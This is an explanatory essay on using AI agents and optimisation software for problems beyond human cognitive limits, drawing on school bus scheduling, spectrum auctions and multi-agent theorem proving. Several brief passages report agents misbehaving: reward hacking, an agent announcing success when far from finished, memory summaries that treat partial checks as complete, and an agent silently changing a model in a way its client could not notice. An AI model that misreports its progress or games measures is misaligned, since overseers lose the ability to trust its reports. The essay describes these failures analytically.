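# Using AI Agents on Problems Too Complex for People, and Deciding What Must Stay Under Human Control

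## How a problem can exceed human cognitive limits

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as software, databases or the web. Public bodies, companies and research groups have started giving agents problems that no person or committee can work through unaided. Delegation means handing over a task along with some authority to decide how to do it, and the principal is the person or body the agent acts for.

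Suppose a city council asks an agent to redesign its bus network. The council is the principal, and it delegates the choice of which routes to test and perhaps the timetable. Eventually a question will come up that passenger data can't settle, such as whether a direct bus to the hospital matters more than cutting ten minutes from the commute of a larger number of people. Answering it takes judgement, which means deciding what counts, which exceptions to allow and how to trade one value against another when no agreed procedure gives the answer. Human oversight means the arrangements people use to monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Here it might be an official who can send the timetable back.

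The argument for delegating problems to AI agents starts from the limits of human thought. A problem can exceed those limits if it has too many options, too much data, or too many interacting parts, or if it leaves too little time. People often also disagree about what they want from a solution, which is a different kind of difficulty, and computing power helps much less with it.

### Bounded rationality

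The standard account of these limits comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. Simon was arguing against the perfectly rational decision maker imagined in economic theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, this person knows every available option, foresees the consequences of each, and can calculate which is best. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), adds that the person must also have a single consistent measure for comparing outcomes, however different they are.

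Nobody meets these conditions, and trying to can be foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

In Simon's alternative, decision makers have to search for options because they are not given a list. They start with a rough idea of how good an option ought to be and take the first that is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing". Professional planners also satisfice, either by finding the best answer to a simplified version of the problem or by finding an acceptable answer to a more realistic version. Simon thought neither approach was better in general. In one project, he and his co-workers studied a factory trying to keep production steady while orders fluctuated.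 The full calculation was too large, so they assumed that all the costs followed quadratic curves, which reduced the best decision rule to a simple linear formula. The formula was optimal for the factory they had assumed and, at best, satisfactory for a real one. Simon expected such advice to change as computers grew more powerful. AI agents are a large change of that sort because they can search further, although they still have to stop at some point.

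### Options, data, time and interaction

The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of decisions that produce them. A council that can fund or refuse each of 30 projects has about 1.07 billion possible programmes. A clerk who spent one second on each, day and night, would need 34 years, so in practice people never look at most of them. Ten more projects would multiply the number of programmes by about a thousand.

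When a problem involves a lot of data, the bottleneck is how fast a person can take in information and act on it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts that rate at roughly 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes/no question. For example, a skilled typist copying 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Other activities have similar rates: about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of binary digits, 10 for a professional player of the video game StarCraft, 18 for memorising a shuffled pack of cards, and 28 to 45 for reading. The senses gather roughly a billion bits per second, so only about one bit in a hundred million ends up steering behaviour.

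Zheng and Meister argue that the impression of seeing a uniformly sharp, colourful scene is an illusion, though it makes human cognitive limits hard for many people to believe. Visual resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the table.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second, so pressing the right key counts but pressing it harder adds nothing. The measure therefore suits tasks with a definite criterion of success, and it is hard to see what it would mean for an official weighing a planning appeal. The rates also differ by a factor of ten between tasks, but the order of magnitude is enough to show the trouble with large bodies of text. *The Human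 Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) gives the example of the United States tariff schedule, which ran to 4,334 pages in 2022. At two minutes a page, one reading takes 144 hours, and the reader will have forgotten much of the beginning by the end.

Even a small problem can exceed human limits if there is too little time to solve it. In choice-reaction experiments, where a person must match a response to a signal, people manage about 5 bits per second, enough to pick one of 32 equally likely responses in a second. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car, which has to avoid an accident in a split second, with no time to consult a human controller. The car therefore needs considerable autonomy, which reduces human control. When a problem is hard because it has too many options or too much data, a person can usually still check the answer before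 anyone acts on it, but when time is too short, that check has to happen beforehand, when people set the rules, or afterwards.

Interaction between variables is harder to work around, because splitting up the problem can remove the interaction one needs to understand. A fare cut might raise bus use only where buses run often, which is an interaction between two variables. If this happens only on weekdays, the interaction involves three. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford et al. (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions, using problems that required them to keep all the variables in mind at once. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's account, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), reports that the participants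 were 30 academics, who made remarks such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems.

The result fits what psychologists know about working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan puts its capacity at three to five meaningful items in young adults. Researchers still disagree about why it is so small. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two competing theories. One holds that working memory has a fixed number of slots, and the other that all items share a limited resource, so memories become less precise with each item added.

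The experiment tested only thirty academics, and most real problems can be partly split up, written down and modelled. It found a limit on what one person can hold in mind at once, which is far from proving that a ministry can't handle a policy with five interacting factors. Halford worried that overloaded people may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so decide wrongly, especially under time pressure or in an unusual combination of circumstances.

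### Disagreement about what is wanted

In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on their objectives, and neither appeared to want the other's territory. Yet they argued continually about how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and paying people to supervise play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have compared the return on a little more spending on each. Simon concluded that they could not, because nobody could measure the returns and because the two had incompatible ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a patch of green in a crowded city, and the other as a place for children to play together with adult guidance.

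Simon treated the case as evidence of cognitive limits. People who cannot connect a broad goal to particular actions judge those actions by a narrower goal, and which one they pick depends on their experience and position. An AI agent could now supply part of what Milwaukee lacked, such as an estimate of how many more children would come for each supervisor hired, but the city would still have to decide how much greenery an hour of supervised play is worth.

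Problems of this sort are usually called "wicked," a term from Rittel and Webber (1973). *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* contrasts them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, and counts nearly all questions of public policy as wicked. A tame problem has a clear task and a clear test of success. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and each way of formulating it favors a particular remedy. For example, tracing poverty to a lack of skills favors education, while tracing it to ill health favors clinics. Proposed solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and the people entitled to judge them differ in their interests and values. Nothing in the problem marks it as finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also cannot experiment freely, because a city that builds a freeway to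 see how it works cannot easily correct the mistake.

Rittel and Webber's remark about optimisation bears most directly on AI agents. An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, a system of constraints and a measure of performance. They wrote that setting these up "is the wicked part of the problem", and very likely more essential than the search for an optimum that follows. More computing power speeds up the search but doesn't settle whose measure to use. They added that no theory identifies the best way to distribute what a society produces, so there is no agreed correct answer to this question for a machine to compute.

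Rittel and Webber probably separated wicked problems from tame ones too sharply. Much of planning a bus timetable becomes a tame problem once the council has decided what it wants, and better analysis can end a dispute based on a bad forecast. They concede part of this, since they accept that the mathematical methods of operations research work after someone has tamed the problem. They object to taming it too early, when an analyst fixes the measure of success before the people affected have argued over what it should be.

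People can easily mistake disagreement for complexity. Atreides cites the Colorado River as an absurd result of complexity in government. Under a 1922 agreement, states in the American south-west have allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year, significantly more than the river's average flow. Forecasting a variable river is difficult, but seeing that the allocations exceed the average flow is easy, and even perfect forecasts would not settle who should get less water.

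### The organisation as the comparison

People seldom face large problems alone. Simon described modern organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits" of human comprehension and calculation. Specialists each take a piece of the problem, and lines of communication and authority connect the pieces. Written records store more than people can remember. Markets let people respond to a price without knowing why it changed, which makes use of local knowledge that no one person has in full. No official could master the whole tariff schedule, but an official inspecting a shipment of shoes only needs to find the pages on footwear.

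An AI agent should therefore be compared with an organisation, including its staff, files, consultants and software, rather than with one person. Reading faster than any civil servant does not show that an agent does better than a department. But organisations have faults too. Atreides points out that much is lost in communication between specialists and that gaps keep opening between their fields. In a 1958 study, Simon and a colleague asked executives from different departments to identify a company's main problem from a written business case. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organisation.

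Delegation is also much older than AI. Simon explained the ordinary employment contract with the example of an employer who hires a secretary without knowing which letters will need typing. The secretary does not much mind which letters they are and accepts instructions within some range, so the employer can decide when the need arises. An AI agent gives its principal the same flexibility. Human employees partly set the limits of that range themselves, because they can refuse instructions, but developers and principals have to set the limits for an agent.

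### From Engelbart's clerk to AI agents

The idea of using computers to help people solve problems too complex for the unaided mind goes back at least to the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that the complexity of humanity's problems was growing faster than its population or output. He observed that people can take only small mental steps, and that they solve large problems by breaking them down with the artefacts, language, methods and training their culture supplies. He proposed adding the computer to these aids. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer "clerk" that redraws the building after each change and calculates, for instance, that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect directs the work throughout. With an agentic system, by contrast,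 a person sets the goal and boundaries and the system plans the steps, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, written by a working group of government officials.

Atreides goes much further than Engelbart, arguing that humanity has already built systems too complex for it to manage and that even a moderately sized city exceeds what human teams can handle with established methods. In Atreides's view, consultants would not help, because they have the same cognitive limits as their clients. Atreides looks instead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as an average person across a wide variety of tasks. The paper's evidence is mostly illustrative. A law's page count can show that no individual could absorb it, but is little evidence of how well an organisation copes by dividing the work. Supporting the claim about cities would require measuring what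 teams achieve against what was achievable, which Atreides does not do.

By late 2026 agents can carry out some very large projects with little human direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) adds that one agent led the other 999 and that they finished in 30 hours. The second team also ran a newer model, so the extra copies cannot account for all of the speedup. Running many copies in parallel helps when there are many options to consider, and speed helps when time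 is short. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists other differences from people that matter for large bodies of data: agents work for longer, take in a great deal of information at once and have a breadth of knowledge that no person matches. They are also prone to confabulation (presenting invented things as fact) and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure). Both were less of a risk with Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement to prove was fixed and a program checked every line.

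## Planning problems with too many options to compare

Planners call the set of all possible solutions to a problem its search space. When a school district chooses start times, the search space is every possible way to assign a time to each school. Boston had 125 public schools and three standard times, 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which makes 3¹²⁵ possible timetables, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹. A computer checking a billion timetables every second since the beginning of the universe would have tested about one in 10³³ of them. Neither people nor computers can compare every option, so planning software has to find good timetables while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

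### Boston's buses

School start times affect a district's budget because one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start far enough apart. Moving a school from 8:30 to 7:30 may save a bus or require another one, depending on where its pupils live and which schools are nearby. Transport took more than a tenth of Boston's $1 billion school budget, and staff drew the routes by hand, so they could not easily tell what a new timetable would cost. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the start times set in 1990 had mostly stayed in place, although the city's policy was to rotate them every five years. About 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, while American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Poorer students tended to have the earliest starts.

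The three researchers, then at MIT, began with the routes and split the problem into four steps. Their program first assigns pupils to bus stops, keeping the number of stops low and each child's walk within set limits. It then groups each school's stops into trips. To build a trip, it picks a stop at random and keeps inserting whichever remaining stop adds least to the journey, until the bus is full or the ride too long. It repeats this many times to produce a large pool of trips, then uses an exact calculation to pick a good set that covers every stop.

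Splitting the problem this way could miss how one school's routes affect another's. Serving one school with a few long trips takes fewer buses, but they may arrive too late to go on to the next school. The program therefore keeps several route plans per school, ranging from fewer buses with longer rides to more buses with shorter rides. In the third step, it chooses one plan for each school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible. For 200 schools with five plans each, this involves about 2 million whole-number variables, yet a commercial solver (a general-purpose program for finding the best solution to a mathematical model) can finish in under two hours. In the fourth step, the program gives each bus its itinerary. On artificial districts, choosing from two plans per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%, and adding more plans helped little.

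All of this assumes the start times are already set. To choose the times as well, the researchers would have had to rerun the routing for each possible timetable, which was far too slow, so they replaced the true bus cost with a simpler estimate. For any two trips, they estimated how easily one bus could run both, counting the time it would spend waiting or driving empty. They added these estimates up to get a cost for each pair of schools at each pair of times, such as school A at 7:30 with school B at 8:30. With 125 schools and three times, there are about 70,000 of these costs. The estimated bus cost of a timetable is the sum of those that apply to it.

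Even this simplified problem was too hard to solve exactly for a whole city. Instead, the program starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, and finds the best times for those schools while holding the rest fixed. It then picks another few and continues until it can't improve the timetable this way. If it changes up to n schools at a time, any better timetable must differ from the final one in at least n + 1 schools. This doesn't prove that the final timetable is near-optimal. On artificial data, however, the researchers got near-optimal results even when changing one school at a time, provided they repeated the search from several random starting points.

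### Tracing the trade-offs

The district wanted low busing costs, later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and a fair distribution of the desirable times. No timetable is best for every goal. The Pareto frontier is the set of plans that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Suppose one timetable needs 500 buses and satisfies 60% of families, and a second needs 520 and satisfies 55%. The second is worse on both counts, so nobody should choose it. If a third needs 600 buses and satisfies 70%, choosing between it and the first means deciding whether satisfying another 10% of families is worth 100 more buses.

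To trace the frontier, the researchers combined the goals into a weighted average, searched for a good timetable, then changed the weights and searched again, exploring tens of thousands of trade-offs. A weighted average can miss some plans that belong on the frontier, and an approximate search gives only an approximate curve. Still, the method gave Boston's officials numbers for the trade-offs for the first time. Satisfying individual preferences was extremely expensive, since one extra point on the satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. But the city could reduce both early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children at little or no cost.

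The satisfaction score came from a survey, and schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates, so the curve partly reflected who had answered. Parents at the same school also disagreed. At Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite, but no other time would have pleased everyone.

### A timetable approved and then shelved

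The new routes were projected to need 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes drawn by hand. The district chose to remove only 50 buses in the first year, in autumn 2017, and saved about $5 million. Pupils' average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. The removal of those 50 buses is the better evidence because it shows that the routes worked on real streets, while the other 70 were only a projection. The program calculated that changing school start times as well would have reduced the number of buses to 450.

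In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a new timetable that would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new times. Parents, community groups and city councillors protested, and two weeks after the vote the district shelved the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. Bertsimas and colleagues described the decision as a delay to allow more time to adjust the weights and constraints.

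One explanation, given in *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), is that people felt excluded from the process. The district had spent 18 months collecting feedback from 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff, but much of that consultation concerned broad values. Families could agree that teenagers need sleep without agreeing to a 7:30 start for their own seven-year-old. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, Bertsimas later told an audience that when a change hurts your own children "it is hard to see the big picture". The district kept using the routing software, which is some evidence that families objected to the new times rather than to algorithms in general.

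### San Francisco in 2021

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with the start times of its 133 schools. The researchers used a cruder model of bus costs than in Boston, so they could produce a timetable in tens of seconds rather than 30 minutes. They narrowed the options to a few thousand acceptable timetables and put them behind a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to impose conditions and see which timetables met them. Officials could check at once whether two demands were compatible, without waiting for a researcher to reply.

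By April 2021 the district had chosen its new times, which save nearly $5.5 million a year in transport. The timetable also lined up the end of the day at many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could train together. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin explain the result with a simple model of two teams, researchers and policymakers, who each need the other's progress to continue. In the model, making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either of them faster. Speed helped in San Francisco mainly because it let officials explore options by themselves.

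The plan may have survived for other reasons. A 2019 California law barred high schools from starting before 8:30 a.m. and middle schools before 8:00, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Unlike critics in Boston, those in San Francisco therefore did not have the option of keeping the existing timetable. The pandemic had also moved lessons online, so families' routines were already disrupted when schools reopened with the new times. A comparison of only two cities cannot show how much the spreadsheet contributed.

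Surveys of San Francisco families suggest mild approval of the new times. Among roughly 5,800 who rated them, average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Surprise?* (2023), an analysis by students and researchers. The average was 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families. These figures are respectable for a citywide change, but they don't suggest that the tool found a timetable everyone wanted. The law and the timing probably account for much of the approval.

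### An auction that needed a feasibility check

Legislation set the general aim of the United States broadcast spectrum auction of 2016–17 before the software ran. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, was to buy frequencies from television stations and sell them to mobile companies. This was difficult because the freed frequencies had to be contiguous and the same across the country, as BloombergQuint's *To Improve Wireless Networks, Auction the Airwaves* (2017) explains. Stations that did not sell therefore had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with one another.

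The commission offered each station a price for its frequency and lowered the offers round by round. A station that refused a lower price could stay on the air but needed a channel, so before lowering an offer, the software had to check whether the station would still fit alongside all the others that were staying. This is a yes-or-no question with no trade-offs, but it can be very hard to answer because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Programmers can write such a problem as a long list of logical conditions, such as that two neighbouring stations may not both use channel 20, and give it to a program called a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies them all. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.1 billion went to broadcasters, and all the trades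 were voluntary.

Nobody had to estimate what each station was worth to its owner, because owners showed whether they would accept the current price by staying in or dropping out. Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, show that in auctions of this type a bidder with one thing to sell gains nothing by gaming the system. Its obvious best strategy is to stay in as long as the price is above the lowest it would accept.

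The law left some questions open. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) note in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that the design work included defining the broadcasters' property rights and even some of the performance objectives. SAT solvers cannot help with these choices about who gets what.

### What language-model agents add

The systems in Boston, San Francisco and the spectrum auction were optimisation programs rather than agents. People chose the variables, constraints and goals, and software searched for a solution. An agent built on a language model can take over some of the modelling, but a solver still does the heavy searching. The agent can turn a remark like "mornings are hard for our families" into a constraint, write the code, run the solver, explain the result and try again after a complaint.

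Drossman and colleagues tested such agents on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and 59,049 possible timetables. Interviewing thousands of real parents and officials would have cost too much, so they had language models play 436 of them. Each simulated client had a hidden scoring rule for timetables and instructions to talk like a person. The best agent design found a top-scoring timetable in 65% of conversations, but in only 17% when limited to a single exchange. Asking clients to say everything they wanted at the start raised the single-exchange figure to 26%. Clients often asked for a later start and mentioned crowding only after seeing a timetable that put too many pupils in one slot.

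That design limited the agent to four fixed ways of changing the mathematical model, such as forbidding a start time for one school or capping disruption. A similar agent that wrote its own code succeeded in 55% of conversations, and it made some errors that the client could not have noticed. In one conversation, a simulated principal wanted a later start for Everett Middle School. The agent suggested testing what would happen if some schools had no start time, and the principal agreed. The agent then rewrote the model so that another school, McCoppin, could go without one. When the restricted agent received a similar request that no timetable could meet, it reported the conflict and offered alternatives. A newer model, GPT-5, narrowed the gap between a general chatbot and the restricted agent, but the chatbot still succeeded less often (45% against 63%).

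These results come from simulated clients with fixed preferences and a problem small enough to search by trial and error. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 harder planning tasks in areas such as manufacturing, health care and transport, each with a written brief and several data files. Agents had 45 minutes per task. A hidden program then checked whether the plan obeyed every rule and was good enough. The best agent passed 36% of the tasks and 21% of the hard ones, and transport was among the hardest areas. In 55% of the failures, the problem began with the agent's mathematical model of the task, which missed or misstated a rule or was too large or fragile to produce a valid plan.

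The most recent results are better. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 31 tasks from consulting projects for which clients had paid $3.68 million in total. Agents got the original documents, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client. The best model delivered a plan that met every requirement 88% of the time. Each plan was also scored against the expert solution that the client had accepted, with the expert solution set at 1 and any plan that broke a requirement given zero. On this measure the best model averaged 0.87. The two benchmarks used different tasks, models and pass marks, so the rise from 36% to 88% does not measure progress between June and October 2026. Stronger models have come out since.

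In the October test, agents were roughly at expert level in searching for a good plan but less reliable at working out what requirements the plan had to meet. When they produced a workable plan, its quality averaged between 97% and 101% of the expert's, depending on the model. The best model lost most of its points on plans that broke a requirement. Across the eleven models, errors in formulating the problem were prominent, and coding or delivery was the largest source of error for only two.

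Size may also be an obstacle. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) cites a test on descriptions of industrial problems with between a thousand and a million variables. Language models specially trained for optimisation, which did well on toy problems, got at most 5.5% of these right. The test result is for specialised models, not the strongest general agents, but a single step of the Boston method had about 2 million variables, more than any problem in the test.

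### Hayek's knowledge problem

Planning by machine assumes that someone can get the relevant facts into the model. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that a central planner could never get that information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". The people on the spot have this knowledge but often cannot put it into words, and it goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with those people.

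The Boston routes show the problem on a small scale. The program treated driving times as fixed and known in advance. To allow for traffic, the researchers made buses arrive as much as 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, though unloading may take only three. The extra time made up for things a driver learns only that morning, such as which street is blocked. It also cost money, because a bus waiting outside one school can't drive to another.

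*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and it increases how much information one decision-maker can process. A retailer such as Walmart can now learn from its sales records much of what Hayek thought a local shopkeeper would know best, such as what stock is surplus or what a customer likes. As early as the 1980s, the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

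Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership produces more whenever λ > 1 + 3α. A manager who could get half the return alone has α = 0.5, so coordination would have to multiply the return by more than 2.5. With N similar managers, and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

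λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Halving K doubles the threshold, and AI that raises K lowers it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation can also win below the threshold. But if local knowledge cannot be transferred at all, local ownership wins in the model, which is consistent with Hayek's view.

The reply depends on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's strong premise that AI can do all the cognitive work people do. They accept that even such AI may be unable to capture some knowledge, including knowledge of rare situations with little data and of unusual personal preferences. Current agents have a more basic weakness. In tests by Wang and colleagues, between 87% and 98% of the questions agents asked the client came before they had written any code to solve the problem. For some models, the later questions were more likely to lead to a confirmed fix. Clients often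 can't volunteer what they know until a draft plan gets something wrong, so an agent that stops asking will miss it. And if a parent forms a preference only on seeing a timetable, no data collected beforehand could have included it.

Centralising decisions may also reduce how much local knowledge people gather. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a café manager who owns the shop has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because that knowledge will still benefit them if the franchise deal collapses. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a similar loss, in which people who work out their own situation also add to what the community knows, and an agent's advice replaces that effort. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither shows how large the loss would be.

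People also change their behaviour once they see a plan. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer (2025) worked on dividing a city into school zones. The boundaries affect how diverse schools are, both by limiting where children can go and through the choices families then make among the remaining schools. Boston's program treated each school's pupils as fixed, but parents there have some choice of school. A new start time could lead some of them to choose differently, which would change where the buses need to go. The spectrum auction dealt with this better because its designers worked out how stations would respond and made honest bidding the best response. School districts have no equivalent rule. An agent could recalculate the timetable every month as families adjust, but families arrange jobs and childcare around the school day, and most would prefer a slightly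 worse timetable that doesn't change.

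## Large analyses and research projects done by teams of agents

A solver can search for a bus timetable on its own, but many research projects are harder to hand over because they consist of thousands of interdependent jobs, too many for a single agent to keep track of. A language model works only from the text in its context window, which holds its instructions, some files and its most recent steps. When the window fills up, the agent has to summarise its work and continue from the summary.

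These summaries tend to leave out doubts. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents pursue shared goals for eight hours a day. Each agent updates its memory file after every 40 actions and condenses the file when it gets too long. An agent that wrote "I checked the document thoroughly" will later treat the check as complete, even if it was partial, and other agents may build on the mistake. The agents keep exhaustive records but seldom reread them, so they keep rediscovering lessons they have already written down.

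Cursor, which makes programming software, had the same trouble when it asked one agent to build a web browser. According to Cursor's *self driving codebases*, the agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from finished. Cursor then had the agent draw up a dependency graph, a chart of which parts of the work rely on which others, and started several agents in parallel. They got more work done, but the results were not much better.

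So besides splitting up the task, the agents in a team have to claim pieces so that no two do the same one, store finished work where others can find it, and merge the pieces into a whole. These arrangements can be very simple for a small team. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a job by saving a small file with the job's name, and any other agent that found the file chose a different job.

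### The graph behind the Fermat proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. A version that a computer can check has to spell out every step, however obvious. Only a tiny fraction of the mathematics that Wiles relied on existed in that form, and mathematicians expected writing the full version to take years.

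The first attempts with AI agents failed. Anthropic reports that its agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that members of the lab had helped build.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why sharing a proof among many agents works poorly when they all edit the same set of files. Their edits interfere with one another, and changing one lemma (a smaller theorem used as a step towards a larger one) forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it. Large projects deal with this by sending all changes through a single queue, which then becomes the bottleneck.

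Prove2Me keeps each statement separate from its proof. An agent facing a hard theorem can write a proof that assumes several smaller statements, including some nobody has proved yet. The platform links the theorem to those statements and lists the unproved ones as new jobs. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes. Its main proof on the platform relies on three lemmas and a small supporting result. An agent can prove any of these without opening the main proof, and when the last one is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

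The scheme depends on statements staying the same, so nobody can edit one after posting it. If a statement is false, an agent can post a disproof. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent built on a lemma that a second agent then disproved, and the first posted a corrected version with the missing condition. The person who launches a project sets milestones, which are major intermediate results with one official wording each. Without milestones, agents may state the same lemma in incompatible ways, and nobody can combine their results. Every statement comes with a description in ordinary language, so agents can check whether a result already exists before trying to prove it.

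Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a diary of the run, which began on 7 August 2026 and used dozens of agents. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, and they reached the final theorem on 17 August. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false ones early. They revised the plan as they went. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another agent had labelled as a few days' work depended on a theorem the project expected to take months. Estimates could also be too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

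People occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed three mathematicians' simplified account of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The run is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge plan whose outline already exists. Without an outline, agents would also have to find one, and a shared graph helps less with that.

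DAPLab concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The lab has an interest in saying so, but the failures before the switch and the success after it support the claim. Chen and colleagues offer a second comparison. An earlier project used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing to produce 130,000 lines of checked mathematics from a textbook. On Prove2Me, six agents running on two consumer subscriptions produced 151,000 lines from another textbook for about $400. The second team had newer models and a different book, and the two costs were calculated differently, so the platform may account for only part of the improvement.

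### A thousand agents with general tools

The team of 1,000 agents that repeated the proof in November 2026 did not use Prove2Me and, as Martin describes, had no researcher steering it. It received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), each with a one-line description. It also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas left over from the first project. The lead agent divided the work among the others.

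The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Such a database can safely handle entries from many users at once, unlike a shared text file. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and submitted finished proofs to a shared main version, where an automatic grader checked them. Each also had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory and disk. When earlier teams shared one machine, it ran out of capacity at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of those runs.

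The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first. It wrote a proof one-seventh as long and used a third as many tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. But it had a newer model, at least ten times as many agents, and milestones that were already chosen. Even with the newer model and the chosen milestones, speed increased by a smaller factor than the number of agents. The experiment still shows that ordinary programming tools and a database can replace a specialised platform once someone has identified the main stages of the work.

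### Why long tasks need checks along the way

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The agent then completes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If a check after each step catches nine in ten errors and the agent fixes them, one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

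A single check at the end is much less useful. It might reveal that the work is wrong, but somebody would still have to find the faulty step and redo everything built on it. Errors also become much more likely as a project grows. If an agent in the Fermat project had a 99.9% chance of getting each theorem right, the chance of getting all 29,500 right would be about one in seven trillion. The agents could succeed only because a program tested each proof as they submitted it, and they could try again after a rejection.

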